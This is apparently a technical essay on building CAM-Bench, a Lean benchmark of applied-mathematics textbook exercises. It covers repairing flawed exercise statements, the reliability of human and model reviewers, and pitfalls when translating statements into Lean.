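Constrained repair still benefits from adding a proof, which settles whether a statement is true. Trying to prove the version of Exercise 14.8 that required only invertible matrices would have exposed the error, because that version is false and can't be proved. If the search for a proof fails, however, a person should review the statement before it is discarded. When Long and colleagues gave two automated provers 200 exercises from the finished benchmark, the better one solved 143. They attribute many of the failures to missing library results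 and long chains of lemmas.

### When a narrow repair is too narrow

Some defects affect more than one line. Exercise 7.4 numbered its vectors in two incompatible ways, so changing the numbering in one definition would not have helped without changing the other formulas to match. In Exercise 7.7, a sound repair has to correct both the corners and the formula, although the review clearly identified only the error in the corners. The limit should therefore apply to the reason for each change, not to the number of words changed. A repair could touch ten lines if every change follows from the same defect and the model lists each one.

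Targeted repair may work less well on poor first drafts. DRAGO beat the model's own diagnosis in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a set of constraint problems on which Qwen3-Coder got only 12.0% of its first drafts right. DRAGO raised this to 19.8%, and the model's own diagnosis raised it to 22.2%. The gap was not statistically significant in any single run, but Vaccarino and colleagues plausibly suggest that many of the drafts were too far from correct for targeted repair to help.

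Narrow repair can also be slow. If a statement has three defects and each review finds one, it needs three repairs and three further reviews, and each repair could introduce a new mistake. For a statement with several unrelated defects, it may be safer to discard the draft and write a new target statement from `problem_with_context`, which still has the recovered passages under their labels. The new statement would need a full review against the book, because checking only for the old defects could miss new ones.

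## Reviewing again and deciding what to keep

CAM-Bench never accepts a statement just because it has been repaired. Long and colleagues send the repaired statement back to the same reviewing model to check that the named defect is gone, that no new defect has appeared, and that the whole statement still matches the source exercise.

It is probably better to review the repaired statement from scratch before checking whether the defect in the earlier report remains. A reviewer who starts from that defect could easily overlook other faults. If the repair of Exercise 14.8 had required "invertible" instead of "positive" diagonal entries, it would have ruled out the zero-matrix counterexample but still been false. The repair of Exercise 7.4 fixed the numbering error noted in the review but added a wrong conclusion about storage.

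Repaired questions often have new defects. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports a test in which three models repaired items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using a list of each item's flaws. The share of items with at least two flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the revised items had new flaws. The flaw detector, from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), is a model that applies 19 rules for writing multiple-choice questions. The best models agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time, so some of the new flaws may be false alarms. Many of the rules also concern wording, and a wording flaw matters less than a repair that changes the task.

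### What happened to the 1,550 candidates

CAM-Bench's counts cover one full review and one round of repair:

| Review | Statements | Accept | Revise | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 1,550 | 410 | 211 | 929 |
| Re-review of "revise" statements | 211 | 93 | 67 | 51 |
| Re-review of eligible "hold" statements | 578 | 338 | 94 | 146 |

The 578 eligible statements are the 929 held ones minus all 351 with a missing dependency, so apparently nobody recovered the missing text for any of those.

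The accepted statements total 410 + 93 + 338 = 841, or 54.3% of the candidates. Long and colleagues report that percentage but not the breakdown. Repaired statements make up 431 of the 841 (51%), including 338 (40%) that came through the branch for held statements.

Of the 578 statements in the branch, 512 were on hold because their form didn't suit Lean, and the other 66 because their review was unreadable. Even if all 66 later passed, 272 of the accepted statements, about a third of the usable pool, had first failed on form. An exercise worded as "compute" or "explain" usually had to become a theorem to pass, and Exercise 7.4 shows how much of the original task can be lost. The public entries have no field for the branch. If they did, anyone could check whether models do better on the converted exercises than on the 410 that needed no repair.

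### Why repaired statements failed again

The re-review turned down 358 statements. A statement marked "revise" can have several defects, so the reasons add up to more than 358:

| Reason | Statements |
|---|---|
| Task drift | 110 |
| Form unsuitable for Lean | 95 |
| Unreadable review | 80 |
| Unresolved definition | 47 |
| Missing assumption | 32 |
| Missing dependency | 22 |

Among statements marked "revise", the share with task drift rose from 56% in the first review to 68% in the second, while the share with an unresolved definition fell from 53% to 29%. The share with drift can rise even if repair causes no drift, because the second review saw only statements that had failed the first, and the easily repaired ones then passed, so they were no longer marked "revise". Suppose 100 statements have drifted and another 100 lack a definition, and repair fixes half of the first group and 80%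 of the second and introduces no new faults. The remaining failures are 50 with drift and 20 without a definition, so the share with drift rises from 50% to 71%.

Held statements passed re-review more often than "revise" statements (58% against 44%), but selection also makes this comparison unreliable, because the two branches had different problems to begin with. When a held exercise had an unsuitable form, the first review may have reported only that, even if the exercise's meaning had also drifted.

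Some statements may have passed only because the reviewer was inconsistent. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged model judge on the same chatbot answers, and the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts. CAM-Bench may show the same inconsistency. Of the 211 statements first marked "revise", the re-review put 32 on hold for a missing dependency or an unsuitable form. The review rules require "hold" for either problem, so the first review may have missed it, or the repair may have introduced it. To separate the effect of repair from the reviewer's inconsistency, a builder could send some flagged statements back unrepaired and count how many pass.

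Of the re-reviews, 80 (10%) were unreadable and count as holds, compared with an unreadable rate of 4% in the first reviews. If the statements affected had passed at the same rate as the others in their branches, about 49 more would have been usable, but they may not be typical. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), unreadable output removed 30 of 210 responses, including every response to two questions. Here, long or heavily typeset exercises might similarly be more prone to unreadable reviews.

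### Why the rounds have to end

The 161 statements that the re-review marked "revise" could have gone through another round. More rounds can only increase the number of accepted statements, because an accepted statement leaves the loop and a rejected one gets another chance. Some of the statements added this way are defective but eventually pass review.

Suppose that a reviewer misses 15% of defects, that each review is independent, and that the repairs never fix the problem. The chance that the statement passes at least one of three reviews is

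$$1 - 0.85^3 \approx 0.39.$$

With ten reviews it is about 80%. CAM-Bench's limit of two reviews keeps it to 28%.

Reviews by the same model are not independent, however. Some defects may be ones that it nearly always misses. In the table below, the middle column assumes that the reviewer always misses 10% of defects and misses each of the others about 5.6% of the time, which again averages 15%:

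| An unfixed defective statement passes... | Independent misses | Partly repeated misses | Same misses every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of three reviews | 39% | 24% | 15% |
| all three reviews | 0.3% | 10% | 15% |

Correlation therefore makes repeated tries less dangerous, but it removes most of the protection that comes from requiring several acceptances. A builder who cubes 15% because one model approved an item three times will be far too confident.

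The table assumes that the text stays the same between reviews. In a real loop, each repair produces a new text, which may contain an error that the reviewer tends to miss. The repair also follows the reviewer's advice, so the reviewer of Exercise 14.8 might well have accepted a repair that used its mistaken "invertible" condition.

How consistently a model repeats its own verdicts depends on the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge ruled on each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them. Such consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are right. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, concludes that repeating a judge "sharpens a biased estimate".

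Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

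At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Errors about mathematics may be less correlated than errors about everyday sentences. Still, adding a different kind of check, such as a proof attempt or a mathematician's reading, seems a better use of effort than adding a fourth model.

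Further repair can also damage a statement that was already sound. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a stopping rule from this risk. Let $b$ be the probability that the current version is sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a repair fixes an unsound version, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a sound one. The expected gain from another repair is

$$(1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta,$$

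which is positive only if $b < \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If repair fixes 60% of unsound statements and breaks 10% of sound ones, it should stop once the probability of soundness reaches about 86%. If it fixes 30% and breaks 20%, it should stop at 60%.

Wu and colleagues tested the stopping rule on solutions to grade-school word problems, using a small model and deliberately mismatched prompts. Five compulsory rounds of repair cut the share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 11.6%. With the stopping rule, the share was 72.2%, which was not clearly better than making no repairs. Of the repairs that broke a correct solution, 24% received a majority of the reviewer's eight votes. In a more favourable setting, five compulsory rounds raised the share from 74.0% to 87.5%. The drop to 11.6% comes from a stress test and probably exaggerates the danger for a strong model. But because the effect of repair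 can vary this much, a builder should measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a sample before choosing the number of rounds.

A benchmark builder can stop earlier than this rule suggests, because the rule is for a system that must deliver some answer, while a builder can leave the exercise out. It seems sensible to allow one or two repairs and then hold the exercise until a person has looked at it, or to hold it immediately if the same defect comes back. The record should also give the number of reviews each accepted statement had, since a pass on the third try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

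### How many accepted statements are defective

Even a single review by a fairly good reviewer lets a noticeable number of defects through. Take 1,000 invented statements, of which 30% are defective. The reviewer catches 85% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Defective | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Total | 675 | 325 | 1,000 |

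About 6.7% of the accepted statements (45 of 675) are defective. The reviewer's 15% miss rate is the share of defective statements that were accepted. If 60% of the statements had been defective initially, 20% of those accepted by the same reviewer would have been defective. Better first drafts therefore improve the final benchmark even if the reviewer stays the same.

Suppose the 325 flagged statements go to repair, and repair never makes a sound statement defective. If repair fixes 60% of the defective statements, a re-review with the same error rates accepts 216 statements, of which about 7% are defective. If repair fixes only 30%, the re-review accepts about 159, of which 17% are defective. The share of defective statements among those accepted can therefore vary widely even with the same reviewer, and the pass rate alone does not measure it.

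These error rates are made up, so the 6.7% is not an estimate for CAM-Bench, and CAM-Bench's overall pass rate can't provide one either. Mathematicians could check a random sample from each of the three groups that form the usable pool (410, 93 and 338 statements) and report each group's error rate.

### What leaving exercises out does to coverage

The pipeline excluded 709 of the 1,550 candidates before translation. Of these, 373 had a missing dependency, 161 still needed revision, 95 had an unsuitable form and 80 had an unreadable review. The excluded candidates are not a random sample of the books' exercises.

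Exercises that depend heavily on context are the most likely to be incomplete. If a search finds each dependency 90% of the time, an exercise with one dependency has a 90% chance of being complete, and one with five has a 59% chance. CAM-Bench's stated purpose is to test applied mathematics that relies on local definitions and algorithms, yet almost a quarter of the candidates were dropped because some of that material was missing. The remaining exercises may be the ones that depend least on the book.

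Open-ended and computational exercises are either dropped or rewritten as theorems that state the answer. Which exercises are lost depends on the grader. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) kept only problems with numeric answers. This favoured number theory and combinatorics and excluded proofs, which CAM-Bench keeps.

Leaving questions out can also change which model looks best. Balepur and colleagues found that discarding multiple-choice questions with writing errors changed model rankings more than discarding questions at random did. The flawed questions may have distorted the original ranking, or they may have been harder than the rest or covered different subjects. Repairing the same questions and testing every model on both versions would help distinguish these explanations.

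After translation into Lean, 778 of the 1,550 exercises reached the release. The best result in the main evaluation was 44%, by GPT-5.4 with a proof-search tool and compiler feedback. If we assume nothing about the missing exercises, its success rate on all 1,550 could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. The true range is surely narrower, but we can't tell by how much without knowing what is missing. A table counting the candidates, acceptances, repairs and exclusions for each chapter and type of task would be a good start. Publishing the excluded exercises, as Zhai and colleagues did with their uncertain questions, would also let other people try to repair them.

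### Using solvers' answers to find bad items

Once models have attempted the benchmark, their results offer a check that doesn't depend on the original reviewer. Suppose that five models, listed from strongest to weakest, attempt two items:

| Model | Overall score | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | wrong |
| 2 | 80% | right | wrong |
| 3 | 60% | right | wrong |
| 4 | 40% | wrong | right |
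| 5 | 30% | wrong | right |

The results for item A are as expected, but weaker models score higher than stronger ones on item B, perhaps because its answer key contains a common mistake that the stronger models avoid.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a screening method. Benchmarks usually summarize a model by its average score, which makes sense if all the items measure one underlying ability and a more able model is more likely to get each item right. In that case, no two items should be negatively correlated across a varied set of models, and every item should correlate positively with the total score. An expert then reviews any item that breaks this pattern.

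The main test used each item's average correlation with all the others, calculated with a form of correlation designed for right-or-wrong data. Experts checked the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. The highest rate of real flaws in any benchmark was 42 of the 50 (84%). On GSM8K, the screening led an expert to 16 flawed questions that an earlier revision had missed.

The 84% is the share of flagged items that were bad, so it doesn't measure how many bad items the method missed. Truong and colleagues tested three such statistics on GSM8K, and none found every known flaw. They also counted grading mistakes as flaws, such as rejecting "$7.00" when the answer key has "$7". Lean doesn't make this kind of mistake, so a proof benchmark could have fewer flaws for the method to find.

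It also needs many solvers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, but CAM-Bench's main evaluation used five models. A flagged item may still be sound, since an item that requires an unusual skill can also correlate negatively with the rest. Deleting every flagged item would gradually remove the variety from the benchmark.

Correlation checks have a bigger gap for Lean items. No model can prove a false statement, so every model fails and there is no variation to correlate. A reversed implication that is still true can produce a normal pattern, with stronger models proving it more often. Items with extreme scores are more useful for finding the false statements. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, took the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models got right and the 20 that all 21 models got right, mixed them, and sent them to experts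 without the results, so that the experts couldn't treat a low score as proof of a bad question. For textbook exercises, the items that no model solves may contain false statements, and those that every model solves may have lost the hard part of the task.

Solvers' answers can also suggest corrections, but an expert has to judge them. During the evaluation rounds of a mathematics benchmark described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the question authors corrected four more answers. They changed three to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given and the fourth to a different one. Even a prominent benchmark can need many corrections. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* also reports that Epoch AI revised 135 of its 350 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12 after an AI-assisted review.

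An item that comes back this way should go through the same repair and re-review as a new candidate, with the source exercise beside it. Until it passes, the builder can leave it out and recompute the old scores from the stored responses, as *BioEVAL* did, without rerunning any models. If the wording changes, the old responses to that item no longer count, so the corrected benchmark needs a new version number.

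## How reliable human and model reviewers are

The hypothetical reviewer in the last section missed 15% of defective statements and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. Several research groups have measured real reviewers, mostly on the related task of comparing a problem in ordinary language with its Lean version. Much the same defects can occur there as in rewritten exercises, such as a lost condition or a changed domain. But these reviewers also had to read Lean, and they didn't face the reworded prose that misled Kaliutau's judges, so their error rates are only a rough guide to how reviewers would do on rewritten exercises.

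### ConsistencyCheck

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced ConsistencyCheck, a common test of such reviewers. It has 859 pairs, each made up of a problem in words and a human-written Lean statement of it. Of these, 488 come from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and 371 from ProofNet, which draws on undergraduate textbooks. Two annotators judged each pair independently, then a third, more senior one reviewed their comments and made the final decision. All six people on the team were senior doctoral students doing research on Lean or related topics.

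Reviewers found errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. One ProofNet exercise gives a polynomial ending in $\sqrt{11}$ and asks for a proof that any root has degree at most 80. The Lean version changes $\sqrt{11}$ to 11 and requires the degree to be below 80.

Seven models then judged the same pairs, with the annotators' labels as the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 85.8%. Accuracy counts false rejections and false accepts equally, but a benchmark builder cares more about false accepts. Chen and colleagues don't report the false-accept rate, but it can be calculated from their other figures and the number of labels of each kind, which Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) report in *Sage* as 570 sound and 289 defective.

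Gemini accepted 96.9% of the sound statements, or about 552. Those made up 84.4% of everything it accepted, so it accepted about 654 statements, and the other 102 were defective. It therefore passed about 35% of the 289 defective statements. The same calculation works for GPT-5 and for the reviewer in Sage, a system that translates problems into Lean:

| Reviewer | Date of score | Accuracy | Defective statements accepted |
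|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 85.8% | about 35% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 82.5% | about 20% |
| Sage | September 2026 | 85.7% | about 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, direct question | September 2026 | 88.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, structured audit | September 2026 | 80.7% | 13% |

The most accurate model of October 2025 was a poor gatekeeper, and the least accurate method in the table let through the fewest defects. (The label counts don't quite match the two error rates above, which imply about 223 defective statements. The annotators also marked a miniF2F statement as incorrect if it contained an answer that the problem didn't give, which may explain the difference.)

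The DeepSeek results come from Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*. Their sample was 300 pairs, half of them defective, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable with the others. The direct method prompts the model once to judge whether the Lean statement means the same as the text. In the structured audit, the model first sets out the logical structure of the source, with quotations. An ordinary program then splits both versions into objects, hypotheses and claims. The model matches these across the two versions and records how each pair is related. The program checks this record, grades each pair and takes the lowest grade as the result. The audit missed 19 defective statements, compared with 27 for the direct method, but it raised 39 false alarms instead of 8 and cost about 20 times as much.

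Newer models haven't clearly outperformed older ones on this test. GPT-5.2 scored 82.1% in May 2026 (Patel, Arias and colleagues, *MathAtlas*, 2026), and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 84.9% with a different prompt.

Patel and colleagues also built a test from graduate textbooks, with 200 labelled theorem statements and definitions. CriticLean-14B, a model trained to judge Lean translations, scored 81.7% on ConsistencyCheck but 56% on the textbook statements, which is little better than guessing if the labels are roughly balanced. GPT-5.2 reached 80% on the statements and 86% on the definitions, helped by a prompt with examples from the same collection. Benchmark builders should therefore test a reviewer on exercises from the books they are using, rather than rely on its score elsewhere.

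### Which standard the labels follow

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be disagreements about the standard. Zhao and colleagues went through their 300 pairs again with a stricter rule: a Lean statement is consistent only if it restates the text, apart from conversions that a reader sees at a glance. Claude Opus 5.5 screened each pair without seeing the original label or the judges' verdicts, and the researchers confirmed every result. Of the 150 statements that the annotators had called consistent:

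- 94 met the stricter rule;
- 36 were equivalent to the text, but only after an argument;
- 12 relied on a reading or assumption that the text doesn't state;
- 8 were not equivalent to the text at all.

The last group is the most worrying because a panel of trained annotators had approved all eight items. In one of them, the text describes two permutations that move no element in common and whose product is the identity. The Lean version requires exactly one of the two to move each element. No such permutations can have the identity as their product, so the theorem is vacuously true.

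With the new labels, 206 of the 300 statements count as defective. The direct question missed 75 of them (36%) and the structured audit missed 46 (22%). The comparison somewhat favours the audit, because the researchers who built it also chose the rule, and the audit applies that rule.

The 12 statements with unstated assumptions matter most for textbook exercises. One exercise concerns normal operators on complex inner-product spaces and asks for a proof that each of them has a square root. Its Lean version adds the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which the book assumes throughout. The annotators accepted the Lean statement, but Zhao and colleagues count it as defective because the condition isn't in the text they were given.

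The annotators were right if a benchmark is meant to keep the assumptions an exercise takes from its chapter. Before comparing reviewers, a builder should write down the rule for handling these assumptions and give all reviewers the same passages from the book.

### Mistakes that remain after expert review

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, show what models can add after careful human work. Over ten months, mathematicians with Lean experience translated the main results of 50 research papers by hand. They then reviewed every statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and departures from the paper. After this review, they ran three AI audits on each file, first with Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again.

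The audits found mistakes in the formalisation of 11 of the 50 papers (22%). In seven others, the paper itself lacked an assumption, so its theorem was false as printed. The remaining 32 had no mathematically significant problem. Human judgment was the reference standard, since the team checked every AI finding before fixing anything.

The omissions in the papers were mostly trivial, and many concerned extreme cases. For example, one theorem about random polynomials fails for degree 2, and another result needs a set to be nonempty. A specialist overlooks such gaps because the intended meaning is obvious, but Lean checks the statement exactly as written. The audit prompt encouraged the models to test special cases and look for a simple disproof, which is a good way to find such errors.

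The result supports having a model check work that experts have already approved, but it doesn't show that the models were better reviewers than the mathematicians. The human review came first and had already removed the errors that people noticed, including a definition in one paper that had "least" instead of "greatest". If the models had gone first, people might have found mistakes that the models had missed. Browning and colleagues also don't say how many of the AI findings were false alarms.

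Larger collections also need many corrections. FormalConjectures, a public repository of mainly open problems stated in Lean, had 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for faulty formalisations. Dividing these counts doesn't give an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and one fix may cover several statements. The counts also leave out any faults that haven't been fixed.

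### Two models that must agree

Another approach is to accept a statement only if two models approve it. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, April 2026) did this for Lean translations of 400 theorems from open textbooks and lecture notes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded translations for faithfulness from 0 to 10, and a translation passed if it compiled and both grades were at least 9. A Lean expert then graded 138 accepted translations on the same scale. Three (2.2%) fell below 9; the expert gave them grades between 5 and 7, while the models had given them 10.

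This audit measures precision, the share of accepted translations that are faithful. Because the expert saw no rejected translations, the audit can't measure recall, the share of faithful translations that the models accepted. It also can't measure the share of defective translations that the models accepted. Three false accepts would be a good result if the models had caught 100 other defective translations, but a bad one if they had caught none.

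The expert also saw the models' grades, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer who knows that two models gave a translation 10 out of 10 may read it less critically, or settle a doubtful case in the models' favour. The expert's grade matched the models' exactly in 115 of the 138 cases, and we can't tell how much of that agreement was independent. The three low grades show only that the expert didn't approve everything.

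Largely the same researchers dealt with both problems in a follow-up. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, kept the same two judges and the same threshold. Three reviewers who couldn't see the judges' verdicts assessed a random sample of 59 translations from another system, Aristotle, including ones that the judges had rejected. Among the 53 that compiled, the majority view of the reviewers was:

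| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both models | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| Rejected | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 47 | 6 | 53 |

Precision is 96%, close to the April result, so the unblinded expert probably did not distort that result much. Recall is 94%. Yet the judges accepted two of the six unfaithful translations. With only six cases, the true rate could be far from one in three, but the table shows that a reviewer can have high precision and still be poor at catching errors when most of the material is sound.

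Results from a larger sample look better. The same reviewers assessed all 67 compiling translations by the researchers' own system that the judges had rejected, and found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. Separately, an expert confirmed that 67 of 70 accepted translations were faithful. If the same error rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, the judges wrongly accepted about 6, or roughly one in ten of the unfaithful translations.

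The human reference is also imperfect. On the Aristotle sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases. One disagreement was over a statement that a map between groups is injective. The map's type in Lean already guarantees that it respects the group operation, and the reviewers disagreed about whether the statement therefore includes that property.

Requiring both GPT-5.2 and Gemini to accept a translation was almost the same as using GPT-5.2 alone. Across all the systems tested, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini rejected just 17 of those.

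The judges also became less useful as the translations improved. When GPT-5.2 graded the work of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 translations that compiled. Newer models, which the researchers had first tested against human labels, reviewed the 54 and classified only four as translation errors. A benchmark builder with good first drafts and an old reviewer may therefore spend most of the repair effort on statements that didn't need repair.

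### Two ways to divide the work

*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses exercises from a textbook on randomized algorithms. People collected the exercises and added the lemmas that the exercises refer to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcribed this material, and a researcher checked every transcription against the original image. Four models then wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each proof right or wrong. People reviewed a random 20% of these verdicts. If they disagreed with at most 20% of the sample, all the verdicts in the batch stood. Otherwise, the batch had to be verified again.

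It makes sense to check every statement but only some of the verdicts. A wrong verdict affects one model's result on one exercise, whereas a wrong statement affects all four models and everyone who uses the benchmark later.

The 20% limit is too loose, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 66.4% and Gemini 3 Pro second with 62.1%, so errors within that limit could easily reverse their order. Claude was also judging its own proofs. And a limit on total disagreement doesn't distinguish false accepts from false alarms. If 15% of the items in a batch were defective and the reviewer accepted everything, people would disagree with 15% of its verdicts, so the batch would pass even though the reviewer had caught nothing. That couldn't easily happen with these proofs, because so many were wrong, but it could with exercises that are mostly sound. Separate limits for the two kinds of error would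 prevent it.

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues divided the work differently for AMBER, their benchmark of 200 applied-mathematics problems in Lean. Experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements. A model then compared every statement with its problem, checking the variables, conditions, goal and library definitions, and people gave priority to the ones it flagged. Several rounds of human review followed, and in each round at least two Lean experts examined every problem, whether or not the model had flagged it.

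This is the safer design when the benchmark is small enough. Even so, two experts per problem don't guarantee a clean result, and Yang and colleagues' account of the review doesn't say how many errors either stage caught. One example in their paper asks for the minimum of

$$\tfrac12 x^TAx + b^Tx,$$

where $A$ is an $n \times n$ positive definite matrix. The Lean version printed beside it has no condition that $A$ is positive definite, without which there may be no minimum, and it gives $b$ three entries whatever $n$ is. The released file may well be correct, since the printed code may be a shortened or mistyped copy. But these are defects that the screening prompt specifically covers.

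### Choosing what people check

A second model helps if it catches defects that the first one misses. A builder can test this on just a few hundred statements by counting how often the second model rejects one that the first accepted, then having a person decide which was right. If there are only a handful of such cases, as with GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the second model is hardly worth running. Changing the method may help more than changing the model. The direct question and the structured audit used the same DeepSeek model but gave different verdicts on 67 of the 300 pairs.

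A person should look at every such disagreement. But a builder who sends people only disagreements and flagged statements will miss the defects that both reviewers accept, and there can be many of these. The counts that Zhao and colleagues publish imply that both methods accepted 116 of the 300 statements. Of those, 32 were defective under the stricter labels and at most 13 under the original labels.

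People therefore also need to read a random sample of the accepted statements. If a sample of 60 has no defects, the defect rate is probably below 5%, since a pool with 5% defects would produce such a sample less than one time in twenty.

A sample of the flagged statements also needs checking, because some of them are sound. A sound statement that is flagged is either dropped from the benchmark or sent for a repair that may break it. If a reviewer's flags are mostly false alarms, the reviewer needs replacing or its instructions need rewriting.

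A sample that favours difficult cases has to be weighted. Suppose that two models disagreed on 100 of 1,000 accepted statements, and that people check 50 from this group and 50 from the other 900. They find 10 defects in the first sample and 1 in the second. The raw rate is 11 in 100, but the estimate for all 1,000 statements is

$$0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 3.8\%.$$

Xu and colleagues oversampled disagreements in this way, and their annotation procedure is worth copying. The annotators saw the outputs in random order, without being told any judge's verdict or which method had produced each output. Xu and colleagues also warn that they finished one judge's prompt after measuring its agreement with people, so this judge may do worse on new material. A builder can avoid this by setting aside some human-labelled exercises until the prompt is final.

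A reviewing model made all the accept, revise and hold decisions in the counts that Long and colleagues publish for CAM-Bench. The 841 accepted statements fall into three groups, and a mathematician checking 60 from each would need to make 180 comparisons with the book.

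## Checking the meaning again after translation into Lean

An approved target statement is still in ordinary mathematical language. Readers can tell from context which conditions an "and" or an "or" connects, and they assume that nobody is dividing by zero. Lean has fixed rules for both grouping conditions and dividing by zero, so a translator who overlooks one can turn a faithful target statement into a formal target with a different meaning.

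### Exercise 9.4(a)

Exercise 9.4(a) of *Numerical Optimization* asks for a proof that six distinct points on a line in the plane do not determine a quadratic uniquely. The Lean version therefore needs a hypothesis that the points lie on a line. Long and colleagues print the first attempt. It requires real numbers $A$, $B$ and $C$ that meet the following condition, with the second line put into words:

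```
A ≠ 0 ∨ B ≠ 0 ∧
[every point (x, y) satisfies Ax + By = C]
```

The translator meant that $A$ and $B$ are not both zero and that every point satisfies $Ax + By = C$. But "and" (∧) binds more tightly than "or" (∨) in Lean, just as multiplication binds more tightly than addition in arithmetic. The actual meaning is

$$A \neq 0 \;\text{ or }\; (B \neq 0 \text{ and every point satisfies } Ax + By = C).$$

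The hypothesis does not restrict the points when $A$ is nonzero, so any six points satisfy it with $A = 1$. The book's claim fails without collinearity, because a quadratic in two variables has six coefficients, and its values at (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,2) determine all of them.

Lean compiled the file because the statement is well formed. The reviewing model flagged a missing assumption and suggested parentheses around "$A \neq 0$ or $B \neq 0$". The corrected version compiled on the first try, and the reviewer accepted it. A human reader could easily have missed the mistake, because the line breaks suggest the intended grouping but Lean ignores them.

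### Functions that always return a value

Translation can also go wrong because functions in Mathlib return a value even where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, subtracting 5 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and the inverse of a singular matrix is the zero matrix. These conventions do no harm if the hypotheses exclude such cases, but they can change the meaning of an exercise when the textbook leaves the condition unstated.

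On paper, the condition $y_k^T s_k \neq 0$ in Exercise 7.2 only keeps the formula meaningful. In Lean, the formula still has a value when $y_k^T s_k = 0$. The fraction becomes zero and the matrix becomes the identity, which is not singular, so the Lean theorem would be false without the condition.

*Beyond Compilation*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a similar case. The source states that a nonempty set of real $n \times n$ matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. It tacitly assumes that the matrices are invertible, but the Lean version allowed any matrices. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every hypothesis, because Mathlib defines that matrix as its own inverse, yet the set doesn't contain the identity. The two model judges gave this translation 6 and 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

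### Translating one block at a time

CAM-Bench's pipeline splits each exercise into blocks before translating it. Exercise 3.12, from a collection of extra exercises for the textbook *Convex Optimization*, starts with a positive definite matrix $A$ and another matrix $B$. The problem is to choose a symmetric matrix $X$ with the smallest possible trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) such that

$$\begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^T & X \end{bmatrix}$$

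is positive semidefinite. The reader has to show that $X = B^TA^{-1}B$ solves the problem and conclude that the trace of $B^TA^{-1}B$ is a convex function of $A$ and $B$. This gives four blocks:

| Content | Type | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| What a semidefinite program is | definition | none here, kept as context |
| The minimization problem | optimization problem | a structure holding $A$, $B$ and their conditions, plus the constraint and the trace |
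| $B^TA^{-1}B$ solves it | theorem | a theorem ending in `sorry` |
| The trace is convex | theorem | a theorem ending in `sorry` |

Algorithms and hints have their own types. Hints stay in the record but usually don't go into the Lean file.

The pipeline then handles the blocks in order:

1. A model translates one block. It can read the Lean code of the earlier blocks but can't change it.
2. Lean compiles the result. If there are errors, a model repairs that block, using the error messages, up to a fixed number of times.
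3. A reviewing model compares the compiled block with its text.
4. If the meanings differ, a model rewrites the block, which goes back to steps 2 and 3.
5. Once the block passes, the pipeline freezes it and moves on.

Without freezing, a model that regenerated the whole file to fix a syntax error in the last theorem could also change a definition that had already passed review. Freezing also makes faults easier to find, since a new fault is usually in the current block or in how it uses earlier blocks. But the repair loop can't correct a bad definition that has already passed review.

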